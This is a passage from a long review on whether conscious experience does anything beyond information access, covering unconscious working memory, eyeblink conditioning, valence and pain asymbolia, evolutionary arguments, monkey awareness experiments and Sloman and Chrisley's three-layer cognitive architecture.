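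Gambarota, Tsuchiya and Pastore pooled the later studies in *Unconscious Visual Working Memory* and found support for the effect, though its size varied with the memory task and the method of hiding the stimulus. Franco-Martínez, Rey-Sáez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, reported in *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect*. Their team included Soto as well as Shanks, who had warned about regression to the mean. In 19 laboratories, 531 people each completed 720 trials. They were right on 55% of the trials on which they reported seeing nothing. People who were better at detecting the first patch also tended to remember it better (a correlation of 0.23), but the researchers estimated that someone with no ability to detect it would still score 52.1%.

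People could reach 55% by clearly seeing the patch on one trial in ten and guessing on the rest, and 52.1% by seeing it on only about one trial in 24. Errors in measuring detection could also inflate the 52.1% estimate, for much the same reason that people who look unaware on a short test are often aware. The researchers found their measures highly reliable, so such errors are probably not the whole explanation. The effect seems real but very small.

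Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, found a larger effect. They flashed a square in one of 20 positions, masked it, and after a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds asked 17 people where it had been. People chose the exact position on 69.1% of trials when they had seen the square and on 22.4% when they had not, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. A visible distractor during the delay made no difference. In a second experiment, people remembered unseen squares less precisely when they also had to remember five digits instead of one, which suggests that this memory shares resources with conscious memory.

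People may have seen some of the squares and mislabelled them as unseen. If they remembered those squares as well as other seen ones, and guessed on the remaining trials, more than a quarter of the "unseen" trials would have to be mislabelled to reach 22.4%. Or people may have guessed the location straight away and consciously remembered the guess. Brain recordings count against this second explanation. When people remembered a square they had seen, certain rhythms over the frontal cortex stayed weak during the delay, and a computer could work out the square's location from activity further back in the brain. Neither happened on unseen trials, although a conscious guess should have produced something similar on most of them. The recordings are weaker evidence against mislabelling, which would affect only some trials and so produce a fainter signal.

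Trübutschek and colleagues suggest that the brain can store information without cells firing continuously. In their model, a stimulus temporarily strengthens the connections between some brain cells, which then stop firing. The connections weaken slowly, so a later question can reactivate the cells. In computer simulations, the network could recover the stimulus's location after several seconds.

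Storage may still involve some ongoing brain activity, though. Gambarota, Luria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Unconscious*, measured a brain signal that usually grows as people hold more objects in working memory. Among the 14 of 24 participants with enough usable trials, the signal was larger when people correctly answered a question about a tilt they had rated as unseen than when they answered incorrectly. The lowest rating meant "I did not see the orientation", so people could choose it even if they had seen a patch. They also had to hold the memory for only about a second.

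### Doing something with the memory

Memory of unseen stimuli can have some structure. In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory* (Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene, 2019), 38 people had to remember where two squares had appeared and in which order. They kept some of this information for two and a half seconds even when they had not seen the squares.

Changing stored information, unlike storing it, seems to require consciousness. In another experiment from 2019, *Probing the limits of activity-silent non-conscious working memory*, people sometimes had to report where an unseen square would be if its position were rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, and they did better than chance. But CEA's *Activity silent non conscious working memory at work* explains that when people had to start rotating, brain activity typical of consciousness appeared even on unseen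 trials. The silent memory probably gave them a hunch about where the square had been, and they consciously rotated that guessed position.

This is among the best evidence that a purely mental operation depends on awareness. However, the researchers identified the signs of consciousness from trials in which people both saw the square and had access to its location. The hunch would also be accessible, so the experiment cannot show whether it had to feel like anything.

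Hidden information also seems hard to use when it appears in an unexpected place. In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task*, Pedale, Karampela and Eriksson (2025) told 27 people which side of the screen a shape would probably appear on. When continuous flash suppression hid the shape, people remembered its height on the screen better than chance only if it appeared on the expected side. Fewer than half as many trials had the shape on the other side, so a weak memory would have been harder to detect there.

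### More confidence but no better memory

All these experiments depend on people reporting accurately that they saw nothing. Samaha, Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociating Perceptual Confidence from Discrimination Accuracy Reveals No Influence of Metacognitive Awareness*, avoided relying on such reports with a matched-performance design. Fifteen people judged whether faint stripes among random dots tilted left or right. In one version of the display, the researchers halved the contrast of both the stripes and the dots. People were about equally accurate with both versions but more confident with the higher-contrast one.

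The same people then remembered such stripes for seven seconds and said whether a clearly visible second set matched. Their sensitivity was 1.32 for the version that had made them more confident and 1.33 for the other. The data favoured no effect by ten to one over an effect of the size that seemed plausible from Koizumi's experiments. When people had to remember three sets of stripes at once, the data favoured no effect by only two to one.

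So people do not seem to remember a single simple stimulus better just because they were surer of it when it appeared. But the result is weak evidence about vivid experience. The stripes could tilt in only two directions, so someone who decided they tilted left could forget how they looked and remember the word "left". People's confidence in the memory task was also almost the same for the two versions, averaging 2.67 and 2.62 out of 4. Samaha and colleagues think people judge their confidence differently when they rely on memory. If so, the stripes may still have looked different, but the experiment provides no direct evidence that they did.

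### A tone and a puff of air

An experience can also change what people expect. If a puff of air hits someone's eye whenever a tone sounds, she soon begins to blink at the tone. In *delay* conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives. In *trace* conditioning, the tone stops half a second to a second before the puff, so the brain has to connect two events that do not overlap.

In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that awareness mattered for eyeblink conditioning only when there was a gap between the sound and the puff of air to the eye. One sound predicted the puff and another did not, and a questionnaire afterwards tested whether people had noticed this. According to *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning*, people who had not noticed still learned to blink more at the predictive sound if it overlapped with the puff, but not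 if there was a gap. Amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for forming conscious memories, showed the same pattern. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning, the version with a gap, "requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge" (quoted in *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*). The groups were very small, with four amnesic patients on each procedure.

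Clark and Squire then changed people's awareness directly in *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999) by giving some participants a demanding second task so that they would not notice which sound came before the puff. This disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning. However, a demanding task also takes attention away from the sounds, which alone might make it harder to connect events across a gap.

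*Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* suggests that people need consciousness here because they have to keep the tone in mind during the gap and pick it out as the sound that matters. If people can remember an unseen square for four seconds, the main difficulty is more likely to be working out which of many events predicts the puff than keeping the tone in mind.

These experiments also use "awareness" to mean knowing that the tone predicts the puff, which is something a participant could report and reason from. Participants who counted as unaware lacked this knowledge, but they still heard the tones and felt the puffs. So even if Clark and Squire are right, trace conditioning requires access to a fact about the tone, and participants with and without that access all experienced hearing it.

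Later work has made the difference between the two procedures less clear. According to *In the Blink of an Eye*, Peter Lovibond and Shanks argued that studies of delay conditioning had measured awareness poorly and underestimated it. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, people alternated between two reaction-time tasks, and pictures from one task predicted a puff of air in the other. Many never noticed the connection, and they did not learn to blink at the right pictures even though they were paying attention to them. When the experimenters explained the connection, people blinked at the right pictures much more. This could be because awareness helps people learn, but *Effects of working memory load and CS-US intervals on delay eyeblink conditioning* notes that people can also deliberately produce blinks that look conditioned.

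Other researchers report trace conditioning where there seems to be no awareness at all. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* mentions reports of it during sleep and under anaesthesia, and *Fishnition* mentions reports in patients in a vegetative state and in people who could not see the cue because it was masked. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found it in some patients who appeared to be unconscious, but thought these patients might have some consciousness left. These patients cannot show whether trace conditioning requires consciousness unless we can tell whether they were conscious without relying on the conditioning itself.

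The evidence looks stronger for learning which action brings a reward. *The value of consciousness* cites experiments by Lina Skora and colleagues in which people apparently had to be aware of a cue, such as a simple shape, to learn how to respond to it. But a hidden shape may be too weak a signal to learn from, and the volunteers in Cortese's experiment learned to gamble slightly better using patterns in their own brain activity that they could not identify.

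### Experience as a source of value

Memories and expectations are perhaps not where most people would look for the effects of experience. It seems more obvious that people want things because of how they feel. In Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry (2022), in *Consciousness matters*, this becomes an argument that experience has a function:

1. Experiences are good or bad for the person who has them, apart from anything they lead to.
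2. People choose what to do partly by how good or bad they expect the resulting experiences to be.
3. So the value of experiences affects what people do.
4. Experiences have this value only because someone feels them, so feeling them has a function.

In their main example, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry compare a meal with an intravenous drip. The drip can supply all the nutrients a patient needs, but even an unappetising hospital dinner seems to offer something more, which they think is the value of tasting, smelling and chewing food. This value can conflict with what the body needs, as when people eat junk food that they know is bad for them. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also mention people who parachute off cliffs for the thrill.

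Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry suggest that the value of experiences works as a common currency. Suppose a man has to choose between a cold walk with friends and an evening at home with a book. To compare such different options, he needs a single scale. If the company is worth 6 to him, the cold −2 and the book 3, he will choose the walk, by 4 to 3. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry think that people make such comparisons among felt experiences, and that this may help explain why consciousness seems unified. They also wonder whether this common currency makes experiences available to the rest of the mind, which would mean that access depends on experience.

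Some researchers think all conscious perception carries some value, however slight. As evidence, they cite a study in which people's brain activity reflected how much they liked faces, houses and paintings even while they were judging the pictures' age. The study suggests that the brain evaluates things automatically. But because people could see all the pictures, it doesn't show that the brain has to experience things before evaluating them.

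The last step of the argument is the most open to doubt. The man's values add up to the same total whether or not he feels any of them. His brain could represent the cold as −2 and the company as +6, add them, and make him go out. Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry accept that not all valuation is conscious, since even bacteria move towards food. So they need to explain what a felt value does that an equally strong unfelt one could not.

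Comparing a meal with a feeding tube does not show that experience explains why people prefer eating, because the two differ in more than experience. Food in the mouth and stomach triggers many signals that never reach consciousness, and some of these might cause the preference. In a fair comparison, a patient would receive all the same signals from her dinner without consciously tasting anything.

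Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also appeal to a thought experiment by the philosopher Charles Siewert, in which people are offered a large reward to lose all experience but go on functioning exactly as before. Most people would refuse, which suggests that they value experience for its own sake. But losing experience in this scenario does not change what anyone does, so something can matter a great deal to people without having any effects of its own. Elsewhere in the paper, Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry say that zombies would have no motivation to do anything, but that cannot be true of beings who function exactly as people do.

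Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry also discuss the blind man who walked down a corridor around obstacles he could not see. He still relied on a guide in everyday life, even after he was told what he could do. They conclude that he was unwilling to find his own way without visual experience. But he also had no access to what his eyes detected, so he could not tell when it was safe to rely on that information.

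### The reply that people pursue experiences

*The value of consciousness* (Cleeremans, Tallon-Baudry and two colleagues, 2025) accepts that unconscious systems could in principle signal value, but argues that experiences do more, because people come to seek them for their own sake. Sweetness may at first have guided animals to energy-rich food, but people now seek it even when sugar harms them. They want the taste, and most have never heard of the brain receptors that produce the pleasure.

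This is a good reason to mention experience when explaining what people want, but it does not establish that experience makes them act. A man who goes looking for buried treasure wants the treasure, but he goes because he believes it is there, and he would go even if there were none. Similarly, someone might go to the shop because she expects ice cream to taste delicious, whether or not unfelt signals could have produced the same expectation. To show that experience plays a causal role here, one would have to show that her past experiences of ice cream shaped this expectation in a way that unfelt signals could not. Chalmers's paradox also arises here, because his zombie twin would also say that he eats ice cream for the taste.

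The 2025 paper also offers a more modest defence. It accepts that value signals without experience are logically possible, but argues that in humans, as they evolved, felt pleasure and pain provide those signals. This is a reasonable way to avoid the zombie argument. It also means that evidence about real people could count against the claim, such as evidence that feelings they do not notice guide their choices just as well as feelings they do notice.

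### Unfelt liking

Piotr Winkielman, Kent Berridge and Julia Wilbarger published the best-known evidence of this kind in 2005. They asked people to judge whether faces were male or female. Just before each visible face, they flashed a happy, neutral or angry face too briefly to notice. Afterwards, people could pour themselves a fruit-flavoured drink. Those who were thirsty poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but the hidden faces did not affect how people rated their mood.

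The result suggests that a positive or negative signal can change how much people want something without changing how they feel, as critics of the value hypothesis would expect. But a short mood rating could easily miss a faint or brief feeling, and some people may have glimpsed the hidden faces. People could also see and taste the drink. The faces may have made it more appealing, and a conscious feeling about the drink could then have led people to drink more.

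There is also evidence against unconscious processing of emotional pictures. Mika Lähteenmäki and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who said they were unaware of a masked picture could not tell whether it was pleasant or unpleasant, and that it did not affect how they responded to the next picture. Their experiments did not measure anything like drinking, so they could have missed an effect on desire.

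The neuropsychologist Mark Solms, whom Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry quote, objects that an "unconscious feeling" is a contradiction in terms. He may be right about the word "feeling", but that doesn't show whether an unfelt signal can make someone want a drink as much as a felt one does.

### Pain that people do not mind

Pain offers a different kind of evidence, because people can feel it without finding it unpleasant. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can say where something hurts but are not bothered by it. *The value of consciousness* describes patients who showed no distress, did not ask for the painful stimulus to stop, and made no effort to protect themselves even when it could have caused lasting damage. Some people who have had a cingulotomy, an operation that destroys part of the cingulate cortex to relieve chronic pain, also say they still feel the pain but no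 longer care about it.

Conversely, in 1999 Markus Ploner and colleagues described a man who had lost normal feeling in his left hand and arm after a stroke. When they applied painful laser heat to the hand, he could not say what it felt like or exactly where it was, but he found it clearly unpleasant and wanted to avoid it.

These cases are good evidence that sensing a pain is not enough to make someone want it to stop. That desire accompanies the pain's unpleasantness. *The value of consciousness* argues that the unpleasantness explains why people care about an injury and learn to avoid its cause, whereas a reflex only pulls the hand away.

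But brain damage that removes the unpleasantness of pain also disrupts the process underlying it, and that process might also produce the wish for relief. Some philosophers hold that a pain's unpleasantness is just the person's desire for it to stop. If they are right, the unpleasantness cannot cause that desire.

Simple learning about harm does not seem to require felt pain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* describes cats without a midbrain or forebrain that slowly learned which of two tones predicted a shock, and relearned this when the experimenters swapped the tones. People with blindsight can also learn that a stimulus in their blind field predicts a shock, but they presumably feel the shock. Neither case shows whether a person who felt no pain could still dread the dentist or plan to avoid getting hurt.

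### Which effects depend on awareness

People can store information briefly without being aware of it, though they remember much more of what they consciously see. They can also be more confident in what they perceive without remembering it better. The best evidence that awareness is necessary comes from tasks in which people have to do something with the information, such as rotating a remembered location or learning how to respond to a cue. Awareness may also be necessary for learning across a gap, but the evidence conflicts. In all these tasks, the people who were aware also had access to the information they needed, so none of the results is evidence for an effect of experience itself.

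Hardly any evidence separates the effects of experience on emotions and desires from the effects of the processing that accompanies it. Pain usually comes with a wish for relief, and evidence from pain asymbolia links that wish more closely to the pain's unpleasantness than to its location or intensity. It is still unknown whether the unpleasantness has to be felt to produce the wish.

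## Evidence from evolution and other animals

If an unfelt signal could make an injured animal seek relief just as well as pain does, it is hard to see why animals ever came to feel pain. Many biologists think that evolution therefore gives us a reason to believe that experience does something. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Many kinds of animals have experiences.
2. Experience is costly, because the brains that produce it use a lot of energy.
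3. Costly traits tend to disappear unless they help animals survive or reproduce.
4. A trait can help only by affecting an animal's body or behaviour.
5. So experience affects the body or behaviour.

The fourth step seems right. As Fitch and colleagues point out, natural selection cannot favour a feeling that makes no outward difference.

Researchers disagree about which animals have experiences. Among the contributors to the Royal Society journal issue that Fitch and colleagues introduced in November 2025, Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg attribute experiences to all vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their relatives. Nicholas Humphrey includes only birds and mammals, and Joseph LeDoux declines to speculate about animals other than mammals. Animals cannot tell us what they feel, so researchers look for abilities that they think experience supports. But if they decide that bees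 have experiences because bees learn well, they can't use bees as evidence that experience helps animals learn.

Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, describes a similar circular problem. If researchers knew what experience was for, they could look for it in animals whose ancestors faced the relevant problems. But to find out what it is for, they need to compare animals that have it with animals that don't. This circularity is a good reason not to start from evolution when asking what experience does. Evolutionary theory is more useful for checking an answer that other evidence, such as experiments on people, already supports.

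The weakest step in the argument is the claim that experience uses a lot of energy. Brains do use a lot, but an animal needs one to see, remember and move whether or not it feels anything, and Mikhalevich notes that there is no independent evidence yet that experience itself does. The claim also already assumes that experience has physical effects, since using energy is one. An epiphenomenalist would say that the brain uses all the energy and experience uses none.

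Experience could also have spread as a by-product of something useful, as the sound of a heartbeat is a by-product of pumping blood. Mikhalevich cites Elisabeth Lloyd's argument that by-product explanations are demanding, because they have to explain both why selection favoured some other trait and how development ties the by-product to it. Lloyd was replying to scientists who treat such explanations as giving up. Nobody has yet given one for experience. Traits can also acquire new uses. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped them fly. Experience could likewise have begun as a by-product and still have useful effects now.

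Even if the argument worked, it would not show that experience has effects beyond those of access. If the two always occur together, selection for access would be enough to preserve both.

### Valence and feeling

Several contributors to the journal issue think experience evolved because it makes things good or bad for the animal. This positive or negative value is usually called valence. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch suggest that valence lets animals compare different needs on a common scale, as Cleeremans and Tallon-Baudry proposed for people. A hermit crab that finds a new shell has to compare it with the one it is wearing and, if another crab is inside, decide whether to fight. Hermit crabs make these choices flexibly. The nematode worm *C. elegans* deals with competing needs more rigidly, in a way that Brown and Birch think does not require experience.

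However, a crab could bring all this information together and choose just as flexibly without feeling anything. We would expect flexible choice from access alone, so the crabs' behavior does not show whether their valence has to be felt.

Mikhalevich accepts for the sake of argument that selection favoured valence. This counts as selection for experience only if valence and experience are parts of one trait. Mikhalevich adopts a definition on which features belong to the same trait if selection favoured them for the same job, as it did the parts of an eye.

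The answer depends partly on what valence is. Some philosophers think it is a felt quality, so it can't exist unfelt. Peter Carruthers thinks it is a representation of how valuable something is, which an animal could have without feeling it. Slugs and snails, for example, have a circuit that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive and makes them approach or withdraw. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt suspect that this circuit has too few neurons to produce feelings.

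If Carruthers is right, experience may be a by-product. A single brain mechanism might produce both valence and experience, with only valence guiding the animal's behavior. Experience would be part of the adaptation if it also helped guide behavior, whether it did so from the beginning or only after starting out as a by-product.

Mikhalevich argues that even if valence is an adaptation and is always felt, it doesn't follow that experience is an adaptation too. Suppose that a quirk of development made every feather blue. Birds with feathers of another colour would fly just as well, so the blueness would contribute nothing to flight. In the same way, every state with valence might be felt without the feeling helping to guide behaviour. The comparison is less convincing if the badness of pain simply *is* how it feels, because removing the feeling would then remove the badness, whereas a feather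 can change colour and keep its shape.

Mikhalevich's argument also weakens James's case against Huxley, which relied on the match between pain and harm. If selection favoured accurate valence, and feelings merely reflect valence, harmful things would hurt even if valence alone made animals avoid them.

### Alarm, attention and knowledge of minds

Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, propose that experience evolved in stages, each with its own function. The oldest form, which they call basic arousal, consists of pain, pleasure and other basic feelings that do not require focused attention. It works as an alarm. An animal slowly getting warmer can sweat, but one that suddenly enters a dangerously hot place has to stop what it is doing and flee.

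General alertness came later and added selective attention, which lets an animal pick out what matters in a situation, learn more specific regularities and choose between responses. Reflexive consciousness is general alertness directed at one's own mind or someone else's, and it helps with long-term planning and managing a reputation.

Newen and Montemayor give the example of a person holding a very hot plate. The pain urges her to drop it. Because she is alert, she can keep holding it to avoid burning other people or losing her job. Because she can also think about other minds, she may keep holding it just to show how much pain she can stand.

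They admit that an alarm could work without experience, since a person who touches a hot stove starts to pull her hand away before it hurts. In their view, the pain matters afterward, when it keeps her from touching the stove again, makes her rest the hand while it heals, and teaches her to avoid anything else that hurts, even the first time she meets it.

Basic arousal is the only part of this proposal that clearly goes beyond access. Newen and Montemayor regard workspace theory as a theory of access, and they say it describes the function of general alertness. Reflexive consciousness adds knowledge of minds, but a person can reason from that knowledge too. Basic arousal seems to occur even with little access. In one experiment, researchers electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, in anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys woke up, then lost consciousness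 again as soon as the stimulation stopped. While awake, they reacted to painful stimuli but, according to Newen and Montemayor, were not alert enough for tasks that demand focused attention.

Monkeys in this condition should protect an injury and learn from a single painful event if pain works through basic arousal, but do badly at both if those benefits depend on access. Newen and Montemayor do not report such a test, and success would not show whether the monkeys were responding to the pain or to unfelt signals from the injury, which could last just as long. Their appeal to people born without any sensitivity to pain, who tend to die young, has the same problem, because these people lack the normal signals of injury as well as the feeling.

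Some researchers cite an experiment by Robert Hampton as evidence of reflexive consciousness in monkeys. Hampton showed monkeys a picture and later tested whether they could pick it out among others. The monkeys could take the test, which earned a large reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, or decline it for a small reward. They declined more often after long delays, when they were more likely to have forgotten the picture. This is good evidence that monkeys can monitor their memories. But as with human confidence, a signal of memory strength might guide the choice even if the animal doesn't feel it.

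### Unlimited associative learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka base their account on unlimited associative learning, their term for a kind of learning more powerful than simple learning. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* explains that they wanted a sign of experience that would neither depend on an animal's looking human nor rule out every animal without a cortex. Simple learning is not enough to show experience, because people can learn to fear pictures they do not consciously see.

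A bird capable of unlimited associative learning can learn about new combinations of features, for example by avoiding caterpillars with both stripes and spots but eating those with only one or the other. It can connect events separated by a short gap, such as seeing a caterpillar and tasting something bitter a few seconds later. It can build on what it has learned by avoiding a bush where it has seen the bitter caterpillars. If the caterpillars stop tasting bitter, it can stop avoiding them. Such learning requires a brain that combines information from different senses, uses both short-term and long-term memory, evaluates what happens, and connects it with the animal's own actions. Ginsburg and Jablonka think such brains appeared in the Cambrian period, around half a billion years ago, and evolved separately in several groups.

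They use this kind of learning mainly as a marker, a sign that an animal has experiences. A causal hypothesis would be that experience makes the learning possible. But Mikhalevich points out that their account draws on workspace theory and inherits one of its problems. Making information widely available in the brain may be enough for the learning, and experience could be a by-product.

An account based on access alone would therefore predict unlimited associative learning in the same animals. The two accounts would make different predictions only if feeling something improved this learning when access was equal, or if an animal with full access but no feeling could not learn this way. Evidence that many animals learn this way cannot show which account is right.

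### Mates, groups and moments of danger

In the journal issue, Jablonka and Ginsburg also argue that animals' minds influence the evolution of other animals. Prey evolve camouflage suited to what their predators can perceive, and males evolve displays that appeal to choosy females. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes Richard Prum's related idea that some ornaments evolve because animals find them beautiful, even if they don't indicate good genes. A female bowerbird's preference for one bower over another affects later generations, but an unfelt preference would have the same effects if it led her to the same male.

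Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller think experience spread because it helped animals live in groups. On their view, being separated from the group felt bad and rejoining it felt good, which kept its members together. As evidence, they mention that many species try to relieve social pain even when doing so causes bodily pain. This shows that company matters a great deal to these animals, but a drive that isn't felt could be just as strong.

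Harnad objects that the contributors do not explain why anything is felt. The objection applies to all of these proposals and is fair, because none of them identifies a difference that the feeling makes once the preference or drive is in place.

People often say that time seemed to slow down during an accident, although experiments suggest that their reactions do not change speed. Antonella Tramacere suggests that the extra felt time gives the mind more opportunity to work out what to do, and that animals trained to judge durations could report such changes. If the animals made better choices when an interval felt longer, without reacting faster, this would at least link a benefit to a measurable feature of experience. An account based on access alone gives no particular reason to expect this link. However, faster processing in the brain might cause both the longer felt time and the better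 choices.

### Seen and unseen cues in monkeys

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021) made the most direct attempt to separate conscious from unconscious perception in animals, in *Disentangling perceptual awareness from nonconscious processing in rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*. They looked for a task in which people respond in opposite ways depending on whether they are aware of a cue, and then gave the task to monkeys. They tested 145 human adults and four rhesus macaques.

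In the main task, a star appeared on one side of a screen, followed by a target on the other side. Subjects therefore had to learn to look away from the star to look at the target as quickly as possible. The star stayed on the screen for either 250 milliseconds, long enough for most people to see it, or only 17 or 33 milliseconds, in which case people reported not seeing it. In comparison trials, stars appeared on both sides and gave no clue to where the target would appear.

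When the star was visible, people found the target faster than on the comparison trials. They were slower when it was hidden, because it drew their attention to the wrong side even though they had not noticed it. The monkeys showed the same pattern.

*Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals* (Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues, 2021) also describes a guessing game. A star appeared by one of two treasure chests, and the reward was always in the other. The 36 people soon learned to choose the opposite chest if they could see the star, but did worse than chance if it was hidden. The monkeys also learned when the star was visible, but when it was hidden they were right only 43.5% of the time and did not improve over hundreds of trials. Guessing would produce a result like theirs less than once in 5,000 times.

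A weaker stimulus rarely has the opposite effect from a stronger one, so the result is more interesting than a simple failure to learn. But Crump and Birch point out in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* that the visible stars were stronger signals and so may have been easier to learn about. A weak flash might attract an animal's attention without being strong enough to teach it where to look.

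Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to rule this out in people. They told some participants about the hidden stars partway through the guessing game. Many then reported seeing them and did almost as well as people shown visible stars. In another version, participants knew from the start that the reward was on the side opposite the star, so they had nothing to learn. They still did better than chance when they reported seeing the star and worse than chance when they did not.

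These checks show that the strength of the light on the screen does not explain everything, but the signal in the brain may still have varied in strength. People who know that a faint star is coming can pay more attention to it, and the stars they report seeing may be the ones that produced a stronger response. For macaques, Ben-Haim and colleagues have to rely on the animals' similarity to humans. Crump and Birch find this persuasive, but they add that the same argument would not work for bees or octopuses.

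Hampton, who ran the memory experiment with monkeys, argues in *Animal consciousness* that nobody has explained why looking away from a star should require consciousness when people can learn complex movements and rules of grammar without it. He also objects to the claim that Ben-Haim and colleagues' experiment revealed a "double dissociation", the usual evidence for two separate systems. A double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes, but they varied only how long the star appeared and measured performance on a single task.

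Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, thinks the reasoning is circular. People's reports show that the test separates cues they saw from cues they didn't. Applying the test to monkeys requires assuming that an animal that responds as we do also feels as we do, which is what the experiment was meant to determine. He thinks a strong cue might enter a monkey's working memory and help it overcome a reflex without the monkey experiencing anything.

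Gutfreund is right that the experiment cannot refute someone who doubts that any animal feels anything. But most people have other reasons to think that monkeys have feelings, including how similar monkey brains are to ours. For those people, the experiment is fairly good evidence that monkeys, like humans, perceive some things consciously and others unconsciously.

The star experiment tells us less about what experience does, because a person who sees the star can also reason that the target will be on the other side, so access could explain why she looks there. The result fits Jacoby's finding that people have trouble avoiding a word they did not consciously see. In both cases, people needed to be aware of something to act against the response it encouraged, but neither study compared people who had equal access and different experiences.

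### Looking for a common threshold

In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) thinks researchers should test many abilities together. His hypothesis is that experiencing a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier. One is learning to connect information from different senses, such as a smell and a sound. Birch expects people to do this much faster and more reliably when they consciously perceive both.

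Some of the evidence comes from the McGurk effect, in which seeing a speaker's lips changes the syllable that people hear. When experimenters used flash suppression to hide the lips, the effect vanished. Other researchers have reported that people can learn to connect sights and sounds even when they are unaware of both. This result does not refute Birch, because he claims only that such learning is harder without conscious experience.

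Crump and Birch suggest a way to test the hypothesis in animals that cannot report what they see. Researchers would show a bee, for example, increasingly long stimuli and look for a sudden improvement on one task, perhaps around 50 milliseconds. They would then repeat the experiment with other abilities that seem to depend on awareness in humans, such as judging its own performance, learning across a gap in time, and adjusting when a rule is reversed. If only the strength of the signal mattered, there would be little reason for performance on such different tasks to jump at the same point. Crump and Birch think a shared threshold would be convincing evidence of conscious perception, even in an animal whose brain is very unlike ours.

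Such a result would be hard to explain as a coincidence. But a workspace theorist would also expect many abilities to improve together once a stimulus enters the workspace. A shared threshold in bees might therefore mark the point at which they gain access to a stimulus, whether or not experiencing it has any further effect.

In monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain, researchers can compare the affected and intact halves of the same animal's vision. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* describes two such monkeys that used an arrow to find targets in the affected half more quickly and accurately. They had previously failed to report these stimuli. The monkeys could therefore direct their attention to something they probably did not see in the normal way, though they may have seen the arrow.

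In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys moved their eyes around a screen to find a hidden area, and a visual signal appeared when they found it. They could learn from this signal even on their affected side. When it appeared on the normal side, they stopped searching and looked away, but when it appeared on the affected side, they kept looking around the same spot, as if unsure they had found the area.

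## Building a monitor into a cognitive architecture

The monkeys that kept looking around the same spot seemed to lack a signal that their search was over. Nobody can disconnect just that signal in a monkey's brain, but an engineer who builds a monitor into a machine knows what information the monitor receives and can cut any of its connections. The philosopher Aaron Sloman and the cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley think such designs can also help explain what the felt qualities of experience are.

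### Three layers

A cognitive architecture specifies the parts of a whole mind and how they affect one another. Sloman's has three layers that all run at once, and he intended it to cover animals and robots as well as people.

The reactive layer responds to present conditions without considering alternatives. *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* (Cruse and Schilling, 2013) describes an example, a controller for a six-legged robot based on the stick insect. Each leg has its own small network that determines when the leg pushes and when it swings forward, and neighbouring legs exchange a few signals. The robot's gaits result from these local rules and from contact with the ground, without anyone having programmed them.

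The deliberative layer represents actions that the system has not taken and compares their likely results. Cruse and Schilling extended their controller in this direction. Suppose the right hind leg is stretched far back while the other legs are all well forward. If the robot lifts the hind leg, it may fall backwards. A sensor that measures the load on the legs can signal the problem. The network then randomly picks a behaviour it is not currently using, such as a backward step with the right middle leg, and tries it on an internal model of the body with the motors switched off. The robot takes the step only if it works in the simulation.

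Cruse and Schilling credit this system with some aspects of access but not with metacognition. It can detect problems with its legs, but it does not track how well its search for solutions is going. Sloman's third layer, meta-management, handles this by observing, evaluating and redirecting the system's internal processes. It might monitor which goals are active, which plans the deliberative layer has tried and what the system is attending to. If the system keeps returning to a failed plan, this layer can shift attention, drop a goal or make the planner use a different method.

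A monitor may also have information about the intermediate stages of perception. *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016) gives the example of someone who taps her lower eyelid. The scene seems to jump, but she can discover that the change comes from her eye and not from the room. People can develop new abilities of this kind, for example at art school.

The monitor cannot detect many other states. Some sensory details guide a fast movement and are overwritten at once, and if the system keeps no copy, the monitor cannot detect that they changed. People are also normally unaware of most of their metabolism, though they notice some of it when they have flu. Training can make people aware of more of their own processing. Everyone who understands a sentence processes its sounds, word parts and grammar, but only an expert linguist becomes aware of all these levels.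 What a monitor can detect therefore depends on its connections and on what records the system keeps. This would explain how a typist's fingers can slow down after a mistake she does not notice.

### Qualia as states of a virtual machine

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience qualia. Many hold that qualia are private, impossible to describe, immediately known and intrinsic, meaning that they do not consist in relations to anything else. Dennett argued that nothing has all these properties and concluded that there are no qualia. Chrisley and Sloman agree that nothing has them all, but think that qualia exist and that people are mistaken about what they are like. They compare this mistake to an illusion, such as a real stick looking bent in water, rather than a hallucination, in which the object does not exist.

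In Sloman and Chrisley's account, the real thing is a state of a virtual machine, which is a running program described by what it does with information rather than by the circuits that carry it out. When a chess program detects a threat to its queen, for example, the threat is a state of the virtual machine. A list of voltages would not include the threat, but the threat makes the program move the queen, which changes the light coming from the screen. Sloman and Chrisley therefore regard virtual-machine states as causes of physical events. They answer Kim's exclusion argument by saying that the voltages implement the threat and do not compete with it as a cause.

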